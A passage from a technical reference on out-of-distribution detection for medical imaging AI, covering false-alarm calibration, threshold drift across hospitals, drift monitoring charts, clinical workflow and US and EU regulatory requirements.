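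Some false-alarm limits are impossible to guarantee with a small calibration set. With n calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 scans and a 1% limit at least 99. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit, the minimums rise to 59 and 299. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes this point about factory inspection, where 150 normal images are too few to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

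Novello and colleagues applied the same reasoning to benchmark results, which also come from a limited number of familiar test images. They recalculated the AUROCs of 18 detectors so that, with 99% confidence, none of the false alarm rates used to calculate them was an underestimate. Most AUROCs fell by one to two percentage points, which is a small drop but often larger than the difference between competing methods.

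### How many flags are right

When unfamiliar scans are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 scans, 100 (1%) of them unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95 of those 100. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar scans. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

Lotfi and colleagues' flow had a false alarm rate of 61.43% when it caught 95% of coronal organ crops. At that rate, the clinic would get about 6,080 false flags, and only 1.5% of flags would be correct. Even at the flow's much lower false alarm rate on ChestMNIST, 4.09%, only 19% of flags would be correct.

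If π is the share of scans that are unfamiliar, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = πc / [πc + (1 − π)f]

For half the flags to be right, there must be as many false flags as true ones, so f = πc/(1 − π). In the example, f is 95/9,900, or about 0.96%. The next table keeps the catch rate at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Unfamiliar scans | Flags right at 61.43% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
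|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 15% | 68% | 91% |

Benchmarks often contain about as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones, or more, so a flagged image is far more likely to be unfamiliar in a benchmark than it would be in a clinic.

A detector may still be worth having even if only 16% of its flags are correct. Of the 9,410 scans it does not flag, only five are unfamiliar. If checking a flag takes two minutes, staff would spend about 20 hours on the 590 flags, which might be acceptable for 10,000 scans. At the 61.43% rate, they would need over 200 hours and would probably start ignoring the flags long before checking them all.

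A clinic that processes scans in batches can directly limit the share of its flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with conformal p-values. It sorts the p-values of m scans from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k scans. On average, at most a share q of the flags is then wrong. With 10,000 scans and q = 50%, the procedure flags 190 scans only if the 190th p-value is at most 0.0095 (0.95%), close to the 0.96% in the example.

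The procedure doesn't make the detector better at separating the scans. If the unfamiliar scans don't stand out enough, it flags few or none. A stricter limit also needs more calibration scans. For q = 10% and about 105 flags, the p-values must be as low as 0.00105, which requires roughly 950 calibration scans.

### Why a threshold fails at another hospital

A new scanner or protocol breaks exchangeability, so the false alarm guarantee no longer applies. If familiar scans at the first hospital have normally distributed scores, the threshold for 5% false alarms is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If scores at a second hospital are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above the new mean, and 26% of familiar scans exceed it.

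The next table adds unfamiliar scans whose mean score is three standard deviations above that of familiar scans at the same hospital.

| Change in all scores at the new hospital | False alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 standard deviation | 0.4% | 64% |
| None | 5% | 91% |
| Up by 0.5 | 13% | 97% |
| Up by 1 | 26% | 99% |
| Up by 2 | 64% | Almost 100% |

The AUROC within each hospital is 98.3% in every row because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. The first row is probably the most dangerous. Staff would soon notice a large increase in false alarms, but they might welcome a fall in the false alarm rate to 0.4% and never learn that the detector was missing a third of the unfamiliar scans.

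The effect can be even larger with real images. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) set a conformal threshold for a detector of AI-generated chest X-rays. This task differs from OOD detection, but the threshold works the same way. They calibrated it on 3,000 genuine X-rays from the NIH collection, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 other genuine NIH X-rays (4.8%), as expected, but 568 of 957 genuine X-rays from an Indiana University collection (59.4%).

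A second detector, built on the features of a medical image model, had almost the same rate on NIH images but flagged only 15.9% of the Indiana ones. A good result at the first hospital is therefore little help in predicting how well a threshold will work at another.

An OOD detector's flags on scans from a new source would be false alarms only once the clinic had checked that its model works on scans from that source.

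Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, examine more broadly how thresholds transfer between datasets. Their networks detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye, so the threshold separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. They trained five kinds of network on each of three public datasets, with three random seeds, and tested each of the 45 networks on the two datasets it was not trained on. They chose each threshold on validation images from the training dataset to maximise the sum of sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes identified as healthy).

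| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| Other datasets, original threshold | 72.6% | 50.6% |
| Other datasets, threshold reset on 10% of their images | 60.9% | 67.0% |

The share of healthy eyes wrongly labelled as glaucoma rose from 13% to 49%. The type of error depended on which datasets were used for training and testing. Networks trained on the ACRIMA dataset labelled most eyes in the RIM-ONE DL dataset as diseased, with specificities of 10% to 25%. But one of the five kinds of network, also trained on ACRIMA, detected only 49% of the glaucoma cases in a third dataset, ORIGA.

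Some of the loss may come from how Rahman and colleagues chose the thresholds. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA separated the validation images perfectly, so many thresholds worked equally well and the choice among them was partly arbitrary. Without ACRIMA as a training dataset, specificity on other datasets was still only 57.0%.

Resetting the threshold used 48 to 70 labelled images from the new dataset and mostly exchanged one type of error, missed cases or false alarms, for the other. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 61.6% to 63.9%, which could be due to chance. Using 30% of the images raised it only to 64.5%. The underlying problem is that AUROC had also fallen, from 91.3% to 70.2%, and changing the threshold cannot make the model better at telling images with glaucoma from those without. Rahman and colleagues calculate that, after the reset, only about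 6% of positive results would be correct if 3.5% of people screened had glaucoma.

Shahriyar and colleagues compressed their X-rays as JPEG files at a quality setting of 75. With the original threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 82% of the genuine NIH images. Recalibrating on compressed images reduced this to 6.5%, but the share of AI-generated images caught fell from 98.7% to 48.6%, because compression had also made genuine and generated images harder to tell apart.

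Local recalibration also needs enough cases. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) tested a model that outlines 12 organs, using scans from a new site. With 25 local cases and a 10% limit on missed organ tissue, nine organs had non-trivial thresholds under a guarantee that holds on average. Six organs had them under one guarantee that holds with high probability, and two under another.

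Recalibrating on unchecked incoming scans takes less work, but it can make a detector miss unfamiliar scans. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data cannot in general distinguish a drift in familiar scans from an influx of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector flags 26% of the scans at a new hospital. The scores of all familiar scans may have risen by one standard deviation, or 23% of the scans may be unfamiliar and the detector may be catching 95% of them. Raising the threshold until only 5% of scans exceed it would correct the drift in the first case, but would let through at least 18 of every 23 unfamiliar scans in the second.

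### How many test scans are enough

A test that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If a detector misses a share m of unfamiliar scans, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of 300 unfamiliar scans, its miss rate is likely to be no higher than about 1%. Bennett and colleagues' best method caught all 18 failures of a liver model, but with so few cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

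In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Gupta and Monga (2026) tested their detector on 50 brain MRI images and 50 unfamiliar images. They report that it detected all the unfamiliar images and wrongly flagged one MRI image, a false alarm rate of 2%. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.05% to about 11%.

A detector could be excellent or a nuisance in a clinic, depending on where its false alarm rate falls in that range. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar and the detector catches them all. About 95% of the scans it flags would be unfamiliar if the false alarm rate were 0.05%, but only about 8% if it were 11%.

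The test also gives no evidence about how the detector handles unfamiliar images that are truly grey. The detector first rejects colour images by measuring how much the red, green and blue values differ, and this step alone caught all 50 unfamiliar images, which included photographs and X-rays. Gupta and Monga acknowledge that they did not test harder cases such as brain CT or damaged MRI slices.

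The reported 2% is also hard to reconcile with the design. The colour check alone wrongly rejected 6% of the MRI images, or three in 50. An image has to pass both steps, so adding the second step cannot reduce false alarms below three.

In the second step, the detector flags an image if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 80, its top softmax probability is below 0.80 or its entropy is above 1.0. Gupta and Monga chose these thresholds on validation data without aiming for a particular false alarm rate. The entropy threshold is redundant because, with four classes, entropy cannot exceed about 0.72 when the top probability is at least 0.80. The probability threshold therefore already flags every image with entropy above 1.0.

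### Images from the same scan

All these calculations assume independent scans. OrganAMNIST has 17,778 test images, but Yang and colleagues took them from only 70 CT scans, an average of 254 images per scan. If one image from a noisy scan sets off a false alarm, neighbouring images probably will too.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent images such a set is worth:

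N_eff = N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of images, k is the number per scan and ρ is the correlation between results for images from the same scan. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 26.3, and the 17,778 images are equivalent to about 680 independent ones. For a measured false alarm rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from about 0.3 percentage points to 1.6.

| Correlation within a scan | Equivalent independent images |
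|---|---|
| 0 | 17,778 |
| 0.01 | About 5,000 |
| 0.1 | About 680 |
| 0.5 | About 140 |
| 1 | 70 |

The true correlation is unknown, and the formula makes the simplifying assumptions that each scan has the same number of images and that every pair of images from the same scan is equally correlated. Taking more slices from the same scans cannot solve the problem, whatever the correlation. If ρ = 0.1, the 70 scans could never provide more information than 700 independent images.

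The choice of unit, slice or scan, matters just as much when setting a threshold. A clinic usually accepts or sets aside a whole CT scan, while many detectors score single slices. Suppose a scan has 100 slices, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. If one flagged slice is enough to flag the scan, 99.4% of familiar scans will be flagged. To keep the rate at 5% per scan, the rate per slice would have to be about 0.05%. Correlation between slices reduces the problem, but it is hard to predict by how much.

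Computing one score per scan and calibrating on whole scans is safer. The highest slice score is sensitive to a small abnormal region but also to a single noisy slice. The mean is steadier but can hide a local problem. If 97 slices of a scan score 0.1 and the other three score 0.9, the highest score is 0.9 and the mean is 0.124.

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a method that makes one decision per CT scan, using features from the regions that a segmentation model has outlined as tumour. This avoids averaging over the whole scan, but it depends on the model outlining something, which it did on most but not all of the unfamiliar scans.

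Calibrating on whole scans instead of single images greatly reduces the number of calibration cases. OrganAMNIST's 6,491 validation images come from only 16 scans. With 16 calibration scans, the smallest conformal p-value a new scan could get is 1/17, or 5.9%, so a detector with a 5% threshold would never flag a scan.

### False alarms in different groups of patients

Even when the overall false alarm rate is 5%, the rate can be much higher for some patients. If the rate is 2% for 90% of patients and 32% for the other 10%, the average is 5%. Conformal calibration allows this because it guarantees only the average rate.

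*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) reports that software for marking abnormal areas in brain MRI, used with fixed thresholds, had different false positive rates on three datasets of healthy people. The datasets differed in both imaging protocol and population, so either could be responsible.

The most detailed evidence on patient groups comes from disease classifiers. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold for all patients. At each of two hospitals, they compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates. The median difference was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease at one hospital and 6 at the other. The difference was statistically significant for 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second.

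None of the models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital, so a study reporting only AUROC by group could easily overlook a large difference in false alarms. The AUROCs may still have differed, because at the first hospital the test would typically have missed differences smaller than about 8 percentage points. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so a low false alarm rate does not necessarily mean that the model works better for that group. An OOD detector with one shared threshold could show the same pattern, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any.

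Resampling whole patients, rather than treating every image as independent, typically made the differences in false positive rate expected from chance alone 2.1 times as large. An analysis that treats images as independent can therefore find a difference between groups where none exists.

Setting a separate threshold for each patient group could even out the false alarm rates, but each group would need at least 59 calibration scans of its own to give 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below about 1% requires testing 300 unfamiliar scans without a miss for each combination of patient group and kind of shift. Four groups and five kinds of shift would therefore take 6,000 unfamiliar scans. If 1% of scans are unfamiliar, a hospital would have to search about 600,000 routine scans to find that many.

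## What clinical use would require

A hospital that has set a threshold still has to decide what happens to a flagged scan. Suppose its image archive forwards a copy of a patient's abdominal scan to software for detecting liver tumours on axial CT. The scan should go through three steps before a radiologist sees any output.

| Step | What happens | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
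| Metadata check | The software compares the recorded modality, body part and view with those it accepts | The model analyses a scan it was never meant for | Staff have to correct the file, or the reader gets no output |
| OOD score and flag | The detector scores the image and compares the score with the threshold | A possibly wrong output reaches the reader without a warning | A usable output comes under suspicion |
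| Response to the flag | The software withholds the output, shows it with a warning, or sends the scan for review | The reader overlooks the warning and relies on a wrong output | The reader loses a correct output or spends time checking it |

When a scan is flagged as out-of-distribution, withholding the model's output protects the reader from wrong suggestions but also removes correct ones. A warning keeps the output visible, so it helps only if the reader takes it seriously. Sending the scan for review is probably safest when someone is free to review it, but the scan could sit overnight in a list nobody is checking.

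The order of the steps also matters. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that also writes short explanations of its findings. Its OOD check comes before the explanation, so that a suspicious image does not get a convincing write-up. The researchers tested the check on X-rays of other body parts, which a metadata check should usually catch first.

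### What metadata can catch

Medical images normally come as DICOM files, which store information about the scan alongside the pixels, including the modality, the scanner, the patient's age and often the body part. A simple rule can use these fields to reject an MRI or a knee scan without examining the image.

For CT, the file also records the slice's orientation as two vectors, one along the image's rows and one down its columns. In their coordinates, x runs towards the patient's left, y towards the back and z towards the head. The cross product of the two vectors is perpendicular to the slice. An axial slice has the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the cross product is (0, 0, 1), along the length of the body. A coronal slice has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1), so the cross product is (0, 1, 0), from front to back. A few lines of code can therefore reject the coronal and sagittal slices on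 which Lotfi and colleagues' normalizing flow performed poorly.

Metadata fails when it is wrong, missing or irrelevant. If staff choose the wrong protocol, the file records that protocol's body part. A single scan may cover the chest, abdomen and pelvis under one label. Screenshots and exported pictures often lose the geometry, and an ordinary X-ray has no slice direction, so identifying its view depends on what someone recorded. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence of mislabelled exams and warn that such errors can send a model the wrong kind of study.

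An image-based check is most useful for catching unexpected diseases, patient movement during the scan, and files whose labels don't match their contents. Even accurate metadata will not show the first two.

### Triage, second reading and autonomous reporting

The same mistake has different consequences depending on how the hospital uses the software.

In triage, the software moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's list. Under the US definition, as reproduced by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, triage software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every case. If the detector misses an unfamiliar scan and the model overlooks an emergency in it, a radiologist still reads the scan in its usual turn. But the patient is not moved up the list and may wait a little longer while other scans move ahead. A false alarm causes much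 the same delay if it withholds a correct "urgent" result.

In second reading, a radiologist examines the scan and the software provides a second opinion. Missing an out-of-distribution scan matters when the software's wrong output leads the radiologist to abandon a correct reading. A false alarm either removes a useful second opinion or adds a warning that the radiologist has to consider.

In autonomous reporting, no radiologist reads the scans that the software clears, so failing to flag an unfamiliar scan can lead directly to a wrong report. A false alarm only returns the scan to a radiologist, which uses up the reading time that the software was supposed to save. An autonomous system should therefore allow many more false alarms than software used as a second reader.

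A simple calculation shows how much the threshold should move. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, C_e the cost of a wrong output that gets through, and C_w the cost of withholding an output. Showing the output costs qC_e on average, so the software should withhold it when:

q > C_w / C_e

If an error in autonomous reporting is 500 times as bad as an extra reading, the software should withhold any output with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If an error in second reading is only ten times as bad as losing the second opinion, the limit is 10%. These ratios are invented, and hospitals would disagree about the real ones.

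But an OOD score is not an estimate of q, so to use this rule a hospital has to know how often the model is wrong at each level of the score, which requires labelled scans. Even then, a limit of 0.2% is hard to verify, because ruling out a higher error rate with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 accepted scans without an error.

### Control charts for single scans

Zamzmi and colleagues combined OOD detection with statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to detect changes in a production process. Several of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

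Their detector averages the features of the training images into one reference vector and compares each image with that vector using either cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values across the training images set the control limits, μ ± 3σ. With a mean similarity of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, for example, the detector flags any image below 0.81 or above 0.99, so it also flags images that resemble the average too closely.

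Zamzmi and colleagues tested this on CT slices from the MedMNIST organ data and on chest X-rays. These are the results with cosine similarity:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT | Coronal and sagittal CT | 98.0% | 15.2% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
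| Chest X-rays from NIH | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

The study gives two versions of the CT result. Its results table implies a catch rate of 98.5% and a false alarm rate of 11.6%, while other parts of the study give 98.0% and 15.2%. Only the second pair is consistent with the reported accuracy of 91.3%.

The CT detector had an advantage over most OOD detectors because its network trained on labelled examples of all three views, which makes it close to an ordinary view classifier. By the same calculation as for the flow, at most about 2.4% of the coronal and sagittal crops can be indistinguishable from axial ones. The views therefore differ in ways that a network can learn, and the flow did poorly on the same data partly because it failed to use most of those differences.

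By contrast, features from an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels, caught only 1.4% of the coronal and sagittal crops with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, hardly better than flagging images at random.

The chest X-ray experiments are a fairer test because the network was trained only to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays, without any unfamiliar images. But the familiar images in the second and third rows are all adult chest X-rays, so a detector with fixed limits should raise false alarms at about the same rate in both. The jump from 0.9% to 14.9% suggests that the limits, the features or the choice of test images also changed.

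Limits of three standard deviations would give a false alarm rate of 0.27% if the scores were normally distributed. The rate on axial CT was more than 50 times as high, possibly because the limits came from the training images instead of separate calibration scans.

Zamzmi and colleagues also compared their method with one-class classification, which trains a network to map familiar images close to a central point. Their method caught more unfamiliar images in all three comparisons. On CT, however, the one-class method caught 87.2% with a false alarm rate of only 7.6%, so the choice between them depends on whether missed images or false alarms do more harm.

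### Detecting drift in a stream of scans

A flag on one scan concerns one patient, whereas drift detection compares this month's scans as a group with earlier ones. It can reveal a change that no single scan would show, such as a growing share of inpatients, even if each X-ray looks ordinary. A drift alarm should go to the people who maintain the software and scanners, because it does not identify which patient needs attention.

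Averaging each day's scores and applying the three-sigma limits is a weak way to detect drift. If four of 100 images are unfamiliar, the daily average moves by only 4% of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures instead:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k)

Here x_i is the average score on day i, μ₀ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A matching sum tracks falls in the average score. The chart raises an alarm when either sum moves more than h from zero. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily average score.

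Suppose the daily average normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then rises to 1 and stays there. The CUSUM grows by about 0.5 a day and passes its alarm threshold of 4 on about the ninth day. A three-sigma chart has only a 2.3% chance of an alarm each day, so it takes about 44 days on average to detect the change. But when nothing has changed, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 170 days on average, compared with every 370 days for the three-sigma chart.

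Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were unfamiliar. In the second, the share rose to 3–5% for CT views and children's X-rays, and 2–4% for other modalities.

- On CT, the CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart flagged day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits.
- When other modalities entered the chest X-ray stream, the CUSUM detected the change on the first day.
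- It also detected the children's X-rays quickly, but it had already raised false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that X-rays of older teenagers look much like those of adults.

Real drift would probably be harder to detect than the sudden change that was simulated, because a hospital's patients or protocols may change over months. A single unusual patient could also look like drift, since one CT scan can supply more than 100 slices and could fill a day's sample.

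Except for labelling errors, all the changes in these simulations would also appear in the metadata as a different slice direction, modality or patient age. A hospital could run a CUSUM on those fields first. An image-based CUSUM would be most useful for gradual changes that nobody records, such as a failing detector element in a scanner.

Zamzmi and colleagues point out that an alarm does not show what caused it. The children's X-rays also came from another hospital and other machines, so the chart may have detected those differences rather than age. Zamzmi and colleagues did not test what a hospital should do after an alarm, such as retraining or recalibrating the model. They describe the chart's limits as adjusting to incoming data, but in the experiments the limits came from the training images. If the limits did adapt, they could gradually shift with the drift, and the chart could miss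 it.

### A radiotherapy model given the wrong MRI contrast

van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied a case where staff have little time to notice a mistake. At Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden, some patients with prostate cancer have an MRI scan at each radiotherapy session. Software outlines the treatment target, bladder and rectum, and clinicians correct the outlines while the patient lies in position for treatment.

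The model learned from T2-weighted MRI, one way of setting the contrast between tissues. The unfamiliar scans used another, called balanced steady-state free precession, which radiotherapy departments also use. The mistake is therefore a realistic one, and it clearly harms the model. Dice scores fell on all three structures:

| Structure | Familiar contrast | Unfamiliar contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment target, or healthy prostate | 85.7% | 64.6% |
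| Bladder | 94.8% | 78.3% |
| Rectum | 86.6% | 63.7% |

Van Lente and colleagues scored each scan by running the model 50 times with dropout switched on and averaging the mutual information, a measure of disagreement between runs, over the whole scan. The scores separated the unfamiliar scans from the familiar ones perfectly. Karimi and Gholipour's dropout-based score did much worse on unseen organs.

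The test was small, however, with unfamiliar scans from ten volunteers and 65 familiar scans from ten patients. With ten volunteers, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for other perfect results. Perfect separation shows that a suitable threshold exists, but not that van Lente and colleagues chose it in advance and tested it on new scans.

Some of the disagreement between runs may reflect anatomy rather than contrast, because the volunteers had healthy prostates and had not followed the patients' drinking schedule, which produces fuller bladders. Scanning the same patients with both contrasts would separate the two effects. Checking the sequence name in the metadata might prevent the mistake.

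A second score, predictive entropy, helped locate errors within familiar scans. At least 70% of wrongly labelled pixels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly labelled ones were at 0.05 or below. The software could highlight uncertain areas for clinicians, although some would be organ borders that are always ambiguous. Van Lente and colleagues leave it to a future study to test whether highlighting makes corrections faster or better.

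### What US rules ask for

US rules for imaging AI concentrate on describing the right inputs. For triage software, the labelling requirements in the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) include compatible scanners, imaging protocols and requirements for input images. The labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. Manufacturers must break down their test results by relevant factors, and FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* lists imaging equipment as one of them.

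A June 2026 rule sets similar requirements for software that measures structures in scans and may change after approval under a plan agreed in advance. According to the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, the test data must include enough cases from important groups, including groups defined by how the images were acquired. The rule covers software that selects views or outlines organs, which makes that software similar to the models discussed here.

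These rules require a manufacturer to state which images are suitable, but they do not require the software to reject the others. If the label reads "axial CT only", the hospital has to make sure that no other images reach the software.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labelling list compatible devices, acceptable acquisition protocols and all known limitations. Monitoring plans may cover shifts in input data, changes in patients and disease prevalence, and corrupted or missing data. According to the draft, users may be slower to notice a decline in performance when the process is highly automated.

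Most of this monitoring is optional. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for devices in the strictest review category. Manufacturers on every route must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

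The FDA also warns in the draft about filters that discard low-quality images, and the same concern applies to OOD detectors. If the discarded images are the hard cases, removing them can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model finds the tumour in 80 of 100 scans that each contain one. A filter then withholds the output on 20 of these scans, including 15 where the model would have missed the tumour. The model's sensitivity on the remaining 80 scans is 94% (75 of 80), up from 80%. But the software now finds only 75 of the 100 tumours, five fewer than before. The FDA recommends examining the discarded cases to check for this.

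The guidance is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA's page, and even the final version will be non-binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a radiology AI company petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt four types of imaging software from 510(k) review, subject to extra controls and conditions on the manufacturer. An exemption would make monitoring after release more important, because the FDA would examine less evidence beforehand.

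### What EU rules ask for

In the EU, imaging AI already falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to state the limits of a device's use and monitor it after release. The AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, which must be suitably accurate and robust. Their instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, specify the input data. Providers must also monitor these systems after release.

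Those additional duties will now apply later than planned. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products.

The relationship between the two sets of rules may also change. A December 2025 proposal from the European Commission would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to a Taylor Wessing analysis written before the Omnibus became law. A manufacturer planning for 2028 therefore cannot yet be sure which law will contain the detailed requirements.

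None of these US or EU rules sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum false alarm rate for OOD flags. The US rules for triage and measurement software also don't require an OOD detector, so a hospital can't assume a cleared product contains one.

### Prospective tests and responses to warnings

In a prospective study, researchers would fix the threshold first and then follow scans as they arrive. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated their image streams, and van Lente and colleagues used stored scans. Bennett and colleagues tested their liver CT thresholds on routine clinical scans, also taken from databases. None of the three studies measured whether flagging a scan changed the patient's care.

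The FDA has raised the same concern about medical AI in general. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a discussion paper in which the agency said that many products are assessed mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not effectively predict how a product will behave in a changing hospital.

A hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the detector runs on every new scan but staff do not see its flags. This would measure the flag rate and show which flags coincide with errors, without affecting care, but it could not show how radiologists respond to warnings.

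Whether the detector is useful could depend on how radiologists respond to its warnings. Clinicians already dismiss many of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software, and frequent false alarms could lead radiologists to dismiss OOD warnings too. An OOD warning may be even easier to dismiss, because "this scan looks unfamiliar" doesn't identify anything a radiologist can check. Radiologists could act on a more specific warning, such as "the file is labelled axial, but the image looks coronal".

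Reader studies could test this directly. They compare readers with and without the device, and the FDA's draft describes them as the usual way to evaluate imaging software that assists a clinician. Adding a third group, who see the same outputs with OOD warnings, would measure the effect of the warnings. The study should vary the proportion of false warnings, because radiologists may ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

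### Evidence a hospital should ask for

The following list is this reference's own inference from the studies and rules above. No regulator prescribes it.

- **Metadata checks.** The supplier should list the fields that the software checks and explain what happens when one is missing or contradicts the image.
- **Results for each kind of change.** Wrong views, new scanners, other patient groups and unknown diseases need separate catch rates. The supplier should also report how many unfamiliar scans the detector catches after the metadata check has removed the obvious ones.
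- **A threshold chosen in advance.** The false alarm rate should apply to whole scans and come with a confidence interval that allows for several images from one patient.
- **Model accuracy on both sides of the threshold.** The hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong on flagged and unflagged scans, and how many real findings the software withholds.
- **Flag rates by patient group.** A detector that withholds far more outputs for one group gives those patients less benefit from the software.
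- **A silent trial on the hospital's own scans.** Staff should check a random sample of unflagged scans as well as the flagged ones, and the sample has to be large. In the earlier example, five unfamiliar scans were hidden among 9,410 unflagged ones. A random check of 500 would have only about a 24% chance of finding any of them.
- **A reader study with the warnings switched on.** It should report the time that warnings take and how often they prevent or cause a mistake.
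- **A plan for drift alarms.** The plan should name who receives an alarm, who can suspend the software, and how many false alarms to expect in a year.
- **New tests after every update.** The supplier should recalibrate the threshold and repeat the tests before the hospital relies on a retrained model.
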